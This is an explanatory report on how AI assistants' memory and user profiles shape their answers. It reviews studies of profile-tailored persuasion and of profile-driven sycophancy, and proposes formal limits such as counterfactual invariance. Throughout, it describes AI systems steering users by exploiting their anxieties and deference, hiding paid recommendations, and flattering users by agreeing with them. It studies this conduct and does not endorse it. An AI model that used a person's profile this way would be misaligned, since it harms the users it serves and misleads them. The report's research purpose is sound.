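# Limiting how AI systems use personal profiles to influence people: design requirements and what they cost

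## How a personal profile reaches an AI system's answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models do not retain anything between conversations. Their answers depend on their training and on the context window, a limited stretch of text that by default holds only the current conversation. Since 2024, the companies behind these assistants have added software that stores records about each user and adds them to the model's input, so that its answers suit the person asking.

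A user's profile is everything a system holds or can infer about her, whether stored as text or present only inside the model while it computes an answer. Personalisation is any change the profile causes in the system's output. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of its current memory system, shows pairs of answers to the same question. In one pair, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist covering several brands. With memory, it names a part that fits the user's camera housing and warns that probably no single part will work with both makes of flash the user owns.

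Steering is narrower. It means using the profile to move a user towards a belief or choice that she did not ask the system to bring about. Suppose a woman asks an assistant which of two phone plans to buy. Her profile says that she is deaf, recently divorced, anxious about money and inclined to defer to experts. The company that operates the assistant earns a commission on one of the plans. Her deafness is relevant to which plan suits her, because she has little use for voice minutes and a large data allowance lets her make video calls in sign language. The other facts are mainly useful for pushing her towards a plan. The assistant could dwell on surprise bills because she is anxious about money, present the commissioned plan as the experts' choice because she defers to experts, and describe a new contract as part of a new start because she is recently divorced.

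An assistant can steer a user with true statements. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. The paper concedes that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, since many conversations contain both. For example, a warning about surprise bills may be true and relevant, but the assistant may have picked it from a dozen true remarks because the user is anxious and the warning favours the more profitable plan. That choice would be steering because it relied on her profile and pushed her towards a plan when her question did not call for it.

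Facts about a user can affect an answer by four routes.

### Stored memory

Stored memory is text about the user that the system keeps between conversations. Ireri (2025) explains in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* that this text is kept in external files, not in the model itself. When the user asks something, software selects some of the text and adds it to the context window (the model's input) alongside the question. Any of the selected text can then affect any part of the answer.

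Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined what such files contain in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, a paper for the ACM Web Conference. They recruited regular ChatGPT users through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analysed data from 80 of them. The participants had obtained their data from OpenAI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated it. ChatGPT wrote its memories through an internal tool that left a trace in the exported data, so the researchers could match each memory to the message that had triggered it. They found 2,050 memories from 1,058 conversations, belonging to 65 of the 80 people.

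Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without a request. The researchers detected requests by searching for trigger words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests phrased differently, but they would have to have missed a great many for most entries to have been requested.

The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label every entry, and they checked samples by hand. By this count, 52% of entries held psychological information, such as a desire, intention, emotion or belief. Desires appeared in 73% of these entries, but that category includes ordinary preferences as well as life goals, so the 52% doesn't measure how many entries were intimate. One intimate entry recorded a fear of failure over career decisions. Another noted that the user relied heavily on ChatGPT's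 advice, partly because of financial constraints. The phone-plan profile also includes both the reliance on advice and the financial constraints.

Of the 2,050 entries, 28% met the GDPR's definition of personal data, and 7% (about 143) fell into its special categories, such as health and religion. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT was trained not to store sensitive information unless the user asked. Users requested only 84 entries in total, so requests cannot explain all 143. However, the legal labels are less reliable than the psychological ones. On the hand-checked samples, the researchers agreed with GPT-4o 74% of the time about personal data and 93% of the time about mental states.

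How closely the entries matched what users had written depends on the test. Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the material was directly grounded in the user's context, but they measured this by how many of an entry's words also appear in the user's history, which is a lenient standard when the history is long. They also had GPT-4o judge whether each entry followed from the conversation. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased and 14% as logically inferred, and found weak or no support for the remaining 9%. Some of the low scores occurred because the user had uploaded a file that GPT-4o could not see. In other cases ChatGPT had guessed. For example, after a user asked for bands like Nirvana, it saved that the user likes Nirvana.

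The participants were volunteers with at least 100 conversations each, and nearly three-quarters were men, so the proportions may not hold for ChatGPT users in general. The proportions also come from a system that OpenAI has since changed. The company launched saved memories, a list of separate entries, in April 2024. A year later it added a background process called "dreaming" that draws on past chats. *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a much-expanded version on 4 June 2026. The new version works across many conversations and keeps revising its notes, so it will update a note about an upcoming trip to Singapore once the trip is over. The release began with paying users in the United States, and Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*, an Austrian news report from October 2026, says that OpenAI then extended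 it to more countries and plans.

The 96% figure is hard to apply after the change, because a process that summarises chats in the background does not depend on requests. ChatGPT also now draws on more sources, which can include past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected applications such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the page states that the summary may omit details. Remembered facts may also shape the queries that ChatGPT sends to a search engine, and so affect which web pages the model reads before it writes. A user comparing phone plans might then never learn which offers her profile had filtered out.

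*ChatGPT can now remember better* (Arora, 2026) reports gains on OpenAI's own tests. Scores rose from 67.9% to 82.8% for recalling facts, from 55.3% to 71.3% for following preferences, and from 52.2% to 75.1% for questions where the passage of time matters. All three tests measure how well ChatGPT uses what it remembers. As OpenAI describes them, none measures whether ChatGPT leaves out remembered facts that are irrelevant to the question.

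Other products have adopted similar designs. Anthropic says Claude saves memories without being told to and keeps a separate memory for each project. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* adds that ordinary chats now share one memory with Cowork, the company's product for delegated tasks, and that by default Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health. Google's Gemini can draw on a user's Gmail, Photos and YouTube activity, according to *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times carried in May 2026.

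That article also describes a case similar to the phone-plan example. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, told a chatbot about his separation so that it would leave his wife out of a travel plan. The chatbot later connected the divorce with his crowded schedule and then with a frustrating day at work. The separation was relevant to the travel plan, but the software also supplied it for other requests.

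### The current conversation

A user who switches memory off still reveals personal information in her messages. She may write that she has had to watch every bill since her divorce, and ask the assistant to tell her which plan it would choose. The model's context window then contains her marital status, her worry about money and a sign that she defers to the assistant, though none of this came from a stored record. A profile-blind answer is the one the same system would give to the same request with the whole profile removed, so switching memory off is not enough to produce one.

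Conversation also gives the system the user's reaction to its last attempt at persuasion, which a stored file lacks. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that a two-way exchange allows a system to adjust its strategy in real time, and that long exchanges allow persuasion in steps small enough to go unnoticed. For example, if the user replies anxiously to a remark about surprise bills, the system can press the same point in its next message, or turn to what experts recommend if the user seems indifferent.

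### Attributes the model infers

An AI system can use a user's wording, spelling, subject matter and place names to infer things the user never stated. Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, an overview from a privacy think tank, gives the example of a system that assumes a user has a low income because of the region where she lives. Such an inference can alter the answer even if it rests on a stereotype or is wrong.

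An inferred attribute can take the form of text. Ireri recounts an experiment on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView in which University of Zurich researchers had one language model infer people's age, gender, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their posts, then used the results to tailor arguments to them. Reddit users had not known that they were subjects, and after they protested, the researchers did not publish the study. The experiment shows that inferring a profile from public writing takes little effort, but it is poor evidence of how accurate such profiles are.

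The inference can also stay inside the model. A language model processes its input as long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes the next word from them. Knowing what sort of person is writing helps predict the text, so training can lead the model to encode features of the writer in its activations. This can happen even if nobody asks for it and no readable description of the user exists. Deleting stored memories does not remove these features, and the user cannot inspect them on a settings page. Researchers look for them with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict an attribute from the activations.

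### Training on users' ratings

The fourth route is the model's training. Developers collect people's judgements of answers, often as ratings or choices between two versions, and use them to train a reward model, which predicts how well people will like an answer. They then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that this technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, can contribute to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice.

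The system mostly learns about kinds of people through this route, and it uses information from the other three to identify which kind a user is. If users who sound worried about money tend to rate firm, reassuring recommendations highly, the model can learn in training to reassure anyone who sounds worried, without any record of the individuals who gave the ratings. A developer could also adjust a model using one person's data, which the think tank lists as a method of personalisation.

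Material from the other routes can also be used in training. OpenAI says it may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models while the user leaves the relevant setting on. In its description of dreaming, OpenAI also mentions an evaluation in which the model "is then rewarded" for using context about the user correctly. This may refer to a test score or a training signal. If it is a training signal, the model learns to use the profile as a general habit.

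### What steering requires

To steer a particular person in a consistent direction, a system must know something about her, be free to adapt its answers to what it knows, and have a reason to change her. That reason can be anything in the system's training or its operator's business that rewards a shift in her beliefs or choices, and it need not be a motive in the human sense. The commission on the phone plan is one such reason, and the commercial value of attention is another. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, providers recognise that personalisation can lead to longer sessions and higher conversion rates (the share of users who go on to buy).

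A system with knowledge of a user and freedom in how it answers can distort its advice even without a financial incentive. The article in Hindustan Times describes a user who mentions money worries in one conversation and asks for career advice weeks later. The chatbot favours better-paid jobs over ones that might suit the person better, and does not disclose which memory it drew on. Nobody profits from this, and a different remark in the earlier conversation might have pushed the advice in another direction. With a commission, the distortions would consistently favour whatever earns it.

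A limit on steering is architectural if developers build it into the model, its training or the software around it, rather than stating it in a usage policy or a prompt. Telling the phone-plan assistant not to exploit the user's anxiety leaves all three conditions in place and relies on the model to comply. An architectural limit removes one of them. Software could keep the divorce and the anxiety out of the model's input, which removes the knowledge. Training could make the recommendation the same whether or not the user is anxious, which removes the freedom to vary it. The developer could also prevent the commission and the user's later purchase from affecting the model's reward, which removes the training incentive to change her mind.

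Keeping a customer's profile from the system, or having the system give everyone the same answer, is harder to do well when the customer is deaf. The system may recommend a phone plan full of voice minutes that she cannot use.

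## How much influence a profile adds

Limiting a system's use of profiles makes it less helpful, so a limit is justified only if profiles give the system influence it would not otherwise have. Language models can change people's minds without knowing anything about them. Suppose an assistant's standard pitch persuades 30 of every 100 customers to take a phone plan that earns a commission, and a pitch fitted to each customer persuades 33. Keeping the profile from the assistant would prevent only three of the 33 sales.

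To measure what the profile contributes, researchers have to compare a tailored message with a generic message from the same source. Many studies instead compare an AI system with a human writer, which measures how well the model persuades but not how much the profile adds. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven such studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI systems and people persuaded about equally well, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations (researchers conventionally call even 0.2 small). Results varied widely from study to study. The AI system received personal information in only one of the 12 comparisons, so the average almost entirely reflects generic persuasion.

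### Tailored and generic messages

Across four studies in *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (2024), Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write marketing, political and health messages to fit recipients' psychological profiles, such as their personality traits or political ideology. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that these messages were significantly more influential than untailored ones, measured by how persuasive people found them and how much people were willing to pay or donate.

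In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran debates in which OpenAI's GPT-4 sometimes received demographic facts about its opponent. With those facts, it out-persuaded human debaters in roughly two-thirds of trials, according to Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) in *LLM-Generated Ads*. The human debaters had no such facts, so that figure combines the effect of the profile with the effect of using GPT-4 instead of a person. Salvi and colleagues also ran debates in which GPT-4 had no personal facts, and they found that supplying them made it more persuasive. The samples were modest, with 300 participants each for the comparisons with and without personal facts, according to Hölbling and colleagues.

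Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) also studied political conversations, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, and found that personalisation added little to persuasion. They gave models a user's demographic data or initial view of the issue and tried several ways of using it, including instructions in the prompt, further training on examples, and a reward model that took account of the person. Akbulut and colleagues describe the effect as small compared with those of model size, post-training (training that follows a model's initial training on text) and prompts that asked for particular rhetorical strategies. A developer who wanted a more persuasive political chatbot would have gained more from improving the model than from collecting data on its users.

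*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested whether tailoring posts to readers affects charitable donations. Its samples matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant saw six short social media posts, each asking for money for a different cancer charity. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. In each set of three, one post was generic, one addressed the reader's own demographic group and one addressed a different group. Participants then divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. The profile recorded only the reader's age band, gender, political side (left or right) and whether they were religious.

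In the first study, with 658 participants, posts written for the reader's own group did not raise significantly more in donations than generic posts. In the second, with 642 participants, they raised 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts, a difference of about a quarter of a cent per post. The choice of writer had a similar effect in that study, with GPT-4.5's posts raising 13.3% of the bonus and human posts 10.5%.

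Only the second study found a gain from tailoring. Better tailoring by the model cannot explain this, because both studies used the same GPT-4.5 posts. The human posts were different. In the first study, students trained in behavioural science wrote for all the groups, while in the second, ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves and competed for a cash prize. Their familiarity with their own group may account for some of the gain, although the researchers found no significant difference between human and AI posts in how much tailoring helped. Readers in the second study rated GPT-4.5's generic and tailored posts almost equally persuasive, at 4.94 and 4.93 on a seven-point scale. Chance may also explain some of the difference between the studies, because an effect this small can easily be statistically significant in one sample of about 650 people and not in the next.

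### Why the results differ

A profile adds little when the generic message is already strong. Meguellati and colleagues describe an experiment in which Argyle and colleagues found that arguments from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, changed people's attitudes, but personalised arguments did only modestly better than a well-written generic one. Strong generic messages could also explain why Hackenburg and colleagues found only a small effect from personalisation, since some of their systems had training or instructions that made them persuasive to everyone.

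Meguellati and colleagues show that an AI system can write persuasive advertisements using general appeals. In their first experiment, with 400 participants, a language model and human experts wrote advertisements for people high in openness or neuroticism. People preferred the model's versions 51.1% of the time, a statistical tie. In the second, with 800 participants, the advertisements required no profile and relied on general principles such as authority and scarcity. People preferred the AI versions 59.1% of the time, and 63% of the time when the appeal was to authority. The experiments used different advertisements, so the gap between them does not measure the value of tailoring. The phone-plan assistant could tell every customer that experts favour the commissioned plan, and this would persuade many of them.

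Neither the type of profile nor the format of the exchange fully explains why results differ. A personality profile describes how someone tends to respond, whereas an age band and a gender describe a group of millions. This is consistent with the contrast between Matz's gains and the weak results on donations, but Salvi and colleagues found a gain with demographic facts. A dialogue gives a system more chances to use a profile than a single post does, but Hackenburg and colleagues found little benefit from personalisation in dialogues.

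Errors in the profile can cancel the benefit. In Caffier and colleagues' second study, readers rated GPT-4.5 posts written for the wrong group at 4.55, well below the generic posts. An older, religious, right-leaning man might have seen a post aimed at young, secular women on the left. Human-written posts for the wrong group suffered no significant penalty in these ratings. Real profiles also contain mistakes, as the weakly supported ChatGPT memories in the last section showed, and a system using a mistaken profile may persuade less well than one with no profile. Tests with accurate profiles therefore probably overstate the average gain from the profiles that products hold.

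Effects were far larger when the system had live information about the user's body. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people talked to a chatbot through a virtual reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. In each of four conversations, GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion the participant held. In two of them, the software gave the model these measurements and instructed it to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. Before participants learned about the sensing, they rated the sensing chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Over the whole experiment, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% of those without.

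The size of these effects is very uncertain with a sample of 24, and the sensing condition added instructions as well as data. A preliminary test by Wei and colleagues suggests that the instructions are essential. Judges noticed adaptation to emotion in 251 of 252 judgements when the model had both the instruction and the data, in 38 when it had only the instruction, and in 7 when it had only the data. A model may therefore make little visible use of the personal information it has until a developer tells it to. Two of the studies described below also suggest this.

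### Agreement with the user

In the persuasion experiments, researchers or writers set out to change someone's mind or behaviour. A profile can also distort advice when nobody is trying to persuade the user, by making the model more sycophantic. Sycophancy usually confirms a view the user already holds, but it can lead them into a choice that sound advice would have prevented.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied this with real users' histories. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges sent a chatbot the questions they would normally ask one, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts, with and without the students' histories. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person asking to be wrong, and each ended with some version of "Was I wrong?" An answer counted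 as sycophantic only if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

With no history, the models gave such answers 30% to 73% of the time. Adding a memory profile, which software had condensed from a student's chats, raised the rate by an estimated 45 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 in GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference in GPT-5.1 or in Meta's Llama 4 Scout.

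The full chat transcripts contained all the information used to create the condensed profiles, but had much smaller effects on agreement, of 12 points for Gemini, 2 for Claude and 4 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profiles also came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may affect agreement more than the user's information does. Llama 4 Scout's agreement rate, by contrast, rose by 25 points with the real transcripts and by 15 with synthetic conversations that said nothing about the user, so some of the increase did not come from information about the user.

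The same researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explain policies on subjects such as abortion and taxes, then asked the students to rate how closely each explanation reflected their politics. Access to the transcripts made no difference on average. But when a model could accurately infer a student's views, its explanations moved towards those views by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. The students had not asked for explanations that suited their politics, and the model had inferred their views from ordinary conversation.

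Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the effect of the profile from that of a long conversation. They wrote 3,298 messages, each meant to draw unwarranted agreement from a model talking to one of 953 fictional users, and sent them to 14 models. They counted an answer as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. A language model scored the answers and matched the majority human verdict on 92% of a sample of 299. The table shows how much the rate of inappropriate agreement changed compared with the same messages sent with nothing added.

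| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 percentage points |
| The user's own profile, then a long conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| The user's own profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| A long conversation with personal content, but no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
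| A long technical conversation, but no profile | −1.45 |

Each long conversation contained 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), or very roughly 24,000 words. The user's own profile had an effect because it was relevant to the claim she was making. Another user's profile changed little, so personal text alone did not cause the increase. The user's own profile had less influence when other text separated it from the question, so software that inserts a stored memory right beside each new question would recreate the condition with the largest effect, however old the memory is.

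The average increase was 6.97 points, but it varied widely between models. It was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Some of the more recent models in the two studies, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus, were among the least affected, so developers may be able to remove much of the effect through training, though neither study tested why models differ. The increase was about the same whether the stakes for the user were high (6.99 points) or medium (6.94 points).

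The user's wording affected inappropriate agreement more than her profile did. With no profile and only one message from the user, the 14 models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of messages whose writers seemed open to it, a gap of about 20 percentage points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their experiment as a stress test on synthetic users, and it does not measure how often models agree this way in ordinary use. Real memories may also be sparser or less relevant than the profiles they supplied.

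Their study also traced agreement to training. In three collections of human preferences, people chose the more agreeable of two answers more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. They then trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that rewarded qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of test messages, compared with 36.9% when the judge rewarded the opposite qualities. The researchers had picked qualities likely to produce this result, so the gap shows that training can increase agreement even without a profile, but not how large the increase usually is.

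Personal information does not always make a model more compliant. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models randomly generated user profiles with no instruction on how to use them. A judging model then compared each personalised answer with a generic answer to the same prompt, so 50% meant no difference. For requests for personal advice, the judge rated the personalised answer as more emotionally validating 65.8% of the time and more hedged 70% of the time, but as more accepting of the user's account of the problem only 26.8% of the time.

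Kelley and Riedl treat this as greater independence. But the models may also be using the profile differently, because they often challenged the user by attributing her problem to her traits. If an assistant tells an anxious customer that her worry about bills is the real problem, it disagrees with her but still uses her anxiety to change her mind. A test that counts only agreement would miss this kind of steering.

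Profiles made no consistent difference to whom the models blamed in moral conflicts from the same Reddit forum that Jain and colleagues used. The profiles contained random traits, which may give a model less to flatter than a summary of the person's own conversations, and the models had no instruction to personalise. In debates, though, the models became more open to a user's opposing view when they had the user's profile. Demographic facts alone had this effect in the one model tested with them.

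Over ten rounds of argument, a profile by itself did not significantly increase how often the model abandoned its position. The model abandoned its position more often when its opponent, also a language model, built arguments around invented personal experience. Kelley and Riedl found that profiles did not systematically increase sycophancy on exam-style questions with known answers. When models gave way on those questions, it was because the user had challenged the answer. The risk from a profile therefore seems greater in advice and opinion, where no fixed answer constrains the model.

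### Effects on people over five days

Most studies of agreement measure a model's answers rather than their effect on the reader. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a randomised trial in which 992 people completed 4,960 conversations over five days. Each day, participants spent 15 to 20 minutes talking with a chatbot about a topic such as personal boundaries or appreciation in their relationships. One group's chatbot had no personal information, a second group's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's had a description of the participant from a long survey. Participants in the second and third groups noticed the personalisation.

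Most changes over the five days occurred in all three groups. Participants' feelings of closeness to the chatbot rose by about 0.19 standard deviations per session, and they also came to see it as more competent and useful. Personalisation did not significantly alter any of these trends. To test over-reliance, the researchers asked participants to think of uses for a household object, and personalisation did not make them more likely to accept the chatbot's impossible suggestions. In an exploratory analysis, people who had used the chatbot with memory accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions, but the researchers had not corrected this result for multiple comparisons.

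On the first day, participants in both personalised groups were less willing to follow the advice than those in the group without personalisation, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The chatbot with memory had no earlier conversation to draw on that day, but it already had instructions to personalise, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest may explain the difference. Clumsy personalisation may therefore put people off before the system has learned anything about them. Willingness to follow advice then rose in every group, fastest in the survey group.

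Memory may also help a profile grow. The number of facts participants revealed about themselves each day rose in every group, but it rose faster in the group whose chatbot had memory. That group did not report more intimate conversations than the others, so its members may not have noticed that they were telling the chatbot more. This result was exploratory too, and the effect was small.

Personal profiles had no simple relationship to how comfortable people felt seeking advice elsewhere. People in the group without personalisation and in the memory group felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice after the trial than before it. The survey group did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts, even though its chatbot held the most information at the start. Limiting profiles would therefore not have prevented the decline, whatever its cause.

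The trial measured closeness, reliance and disclosure, but not whether a chatbot could move people towards a particular opinion or purchase. The researchers chose the sample size to detect effects of about 0.3 standard deviations, so they could have missed smaller ones. Because they told the chatbots not to speculate about participants, the trial did not test the effect of inferred attributes. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show how attitudes would have changed over the week without one.

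### Influence that users do not notice

Advertising gives the operator an interest in what the chatbot recommends. Tang and colleagues ran an experiment with 179 participants in which a chatbot placed personalised advertisements inside its replies. According to Meguellati and colleagues' summary, people often failed to notice unmarked advertisements, and when the chatbot disclosed them, people trusted it less and found it more intrusive. The customer choosing a phone plan would also be seeing an unmarked advertisement if the assistant did not disclose its commission. A generic advertisement could be just as hard to spot, so removing the profile would not reveal that a recommendation was paid for.

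Disclosure may not undo the influence either. After Wei and colleagues told participants about the sensors, the sensing chatbot's lead in rated persuasiveness shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. But the researchers found no evidence that sensing changed people's opinions less after disclosure. The experiment was too small to rule out a reduction, and disclosure always came halfway through, when people may have been tired or more used to the chatbot. Still, people's ratings of a system's persuasiveness can change without an equal change in how much it persuades them.

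### Which harms a limit could reduce

The best-supported reason to limit profiles is that they can make models too agreeable. Several widely used models are more likely to endorse a mistaken claim or excuse poor behaviour when given a relevant profile. Keeping the profile out of the input should remove that increase. It would also prevent distortions that benefit nobody, such as career advice skewed by an old remark about money.

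Persuasion is a weaker reason to limit profiles. For the average user, a tailored message is at most modestly more persuasive than a good generic one, and a model would keep most of its persuasive power if profiles were limited. A modest gain can still matter to a company with millions of customers, since one extra sale per hundred customers is 10,000 extra sales per million.

A small average effect can also hide large effects on a few people. Suppose tailoring changes nothing for 98 customers in 100 but changes the decisions of the other two, who are anxious about money. Those two bear all of the harm, yet a trial with a few hundred participants could easily miss an average effect of two percentage points. Training can make the problem worse if a model learns to treat vulnerable users differently.

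Much of an AI system's influence would remain even if it knew nothing about the user when the conversation began. It could still appeal to authority, insert advertisements, defer to users who sound confident, and adapt to their reactions during the conversation. People would also still grow closer to it with repeated use. Reducing these effects requires limits on the model's training and the operator's incentives, or at least on how the system uses information from the current conversation.

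None of these experiments tested an assistant that accumulates information about one person for years, as current memory systems are beginning to do. The longest trial of effects on people lasted five days, and several profiles were just a paragraph or a few demographic facts. A longer record would give a system more to exploit and more evidence of which approaches have worked on that person. It would also contain more outdated facts, and a mistaken profile can make a message less persuasive than a generic one. Short experiments cannot show which effect would be larger.

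## What exactly a limit should forbid

Nobody can test a limit on steering without knowing exactly what it forbids. "Do not manipulate the user" is too vague because two people can disagree about whether the same answer manipulates. Research on fairness, privacy and AI safety offers more exact requirements. One is that certain personal facts make no difference to an answer's content. Another sets a numerical limit on the difference they may make. A third allows any difference but removes whatever the system could gain by changing the user.

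### The same content for every profile

Researchers use the term counterfactual invariance for the requirement that a system's answer stay the same when one fact about the user changes. To check it, a tester sends the system a matched pair, two inputs that differ only in that fact, and compares the answers. For the phone-plan assistant, one input might describe the customer as anxious about money and the other as relaxed about it.

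The answers need not match word for word. Language models choose each word partly at random, so even the same input can produce different wording on different runs. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, therefore compare how likely each kind of content is:

p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′)

Here x and x′ are the two inputs, and Y is the system's answer. H(Y) is the part of the answer that must not vary, and h is any particular version of that part, such as "recommends plan A, mentions surprise bills, sounds reassuring". The formula requires each version to be about equally likely for both inputs. If the assistant recommends plan A to relaxed customers half the time, it should recommend it to otherwise identical anxious customers about half the time.

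How strict the requirement is depends on what H includes. Demir and colleagues include conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone, but let names and pronouns differ. Suppose the assistant recommends plan A equally often to everyone but mentions surprise bills only to anxious customers. The assistant breaks the requirement under this broad H, but would meet it if H contained only the recommendation. No general procedure can extract H from free text, so the researchers used a reward model's scores as a substitute in training.

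The idea comes from research on automated decisions about people. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) considers a prediction fair to someone if its probabilities would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. In its example, an insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so the insurer would overcharge them even if it never recorded race. Leaving an attribute out of the input is therefore not enough. The imagined comparison must also change everything the attribute causes, including the colour of the car.

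*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) extended the requirement from protected attributes to any information that should not matter. The requirement is f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), where f is the program's prediction and X(z) is the input as it would have been if the irrelevant feature had the value z. For example, replacing "tasty Mexican food" with "tasty Indian food" should not change a program's estimate of whether a restaurant review is favourable. The irrelevant feature could also be a customer's anxiety about money.

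A matched pair can miss influence that counts under the definition used by Kusner and colleagues. Demir and colleagues change only the words in a prompt that express a person's race or gender. If a tester changes "anxious" to "relaxed" in the phone customer's profile but leaves her message about watching every bill, both inputs still reveal her anxiety. The assistant could give the same answer to both and still be using that anxiety to sell her a plan. A better test would also change the message, but the tester would then have to decide which of her words came from anxiety and which describe her budget.

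### Deciding which facts are relevant

These definitions do not specify which facts should make no difference. Kusner and colleagues take the list of protected attributes as given. Veitch and colleagues leave the choice to the analyst as a "problem-specific judgement". They note that whether it is reasonable to use a film's genre to predict how much a reviewer liked it depends on the application.

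A counterfactual test also requires someone to choose which imagined worlds to consider, as *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out. If the test compares the recently divorced phone customer with a woman who is still married, the divorce bears on which plan suits her, because she may have lost a place on a family contract. The divorce probably doesn't matter if the comparison is with a woman who has always lived alone on the same income.

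Demir and colleagues tried to decide case by case whether race or gender was relevant, using 2,582 matched pairs that differed only in race (black or white) or gender (female or male). An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled each pair using a policy the researchers had developed with experts. It marked 1,737 pairs (67%) as needing the same answer, such as requests for cooking instructions, and 379 (15%) as needing different answers, such as requests for notable female or male filmmakers. It marked the remaining 466 (18%), such as requests for advice before a blind date, as acceptable either way.

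Under the policy, an attribute matters if it makes one version of the request factually impossible, changes which people the answer must list, alters a health or risk assessment, or affects which resources are available. Even among pairs drawn from a collection of health questions, only 87 of 1,144 met this standard and needed different answers.

The researchers describe the labels as value judgments that are open to dispute. The policy also affected the proportions, because it treated positively framed requests as needing the same answer by default. The proportions are unlikely to hold for a full profile, since diagnoses, debts and family circumstances are probably relevant to what people ask more often than race or gender is.

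A fact can also be relevant to one part of an answer and irrelevant to another. The phone customer's deafness affects how many voice minutes and how much data she needs, but it is no reason to prefer one of two equally suitable data plans. If a developer marks her deafness as relevant to the whole request, the assistant may use it to push her towards the more profitable plan. The exemption should cover only the advice about minutes and data.

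### A numerical cap

The ≈ in the formula does not specify how close the probabilities must be. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) provides a way to measure the gap. For each possible outcome, the larger of two people's probabilities is divided by the smaller, and the measure is the logarithm of the largest ratio.

Suppose the assistant recommends plan A to a relaxed customer 50% of the time and to an anxious customer with the same needs 60% of the time. It recommends plan B the rest of the time. Plan A is then 1.2 times as likely for the anxious customer (0.6/0.5), and plan B is 1.25 times as likely for the relaxed one (0.5/0.4). The largest log ratio is ln(1.25) ≈ 0.223. A cap of 0.223 means no recommendation may be more than 1.25 times as likely for one customer as for the other.

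The permitted difference grows with use. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so their log ratios add. Over ten independent conversations, the bound reaches 2.23, or a factor of about 9.3. The difference is this large if the assistant recommends plan B all ten times, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,000 for the relaxed customer and 1 in 9,500 for the anxious one. On average, the assistant recommends plan A five times to the relaxed customer and six times to the anxious one, which is a much smaller difference.

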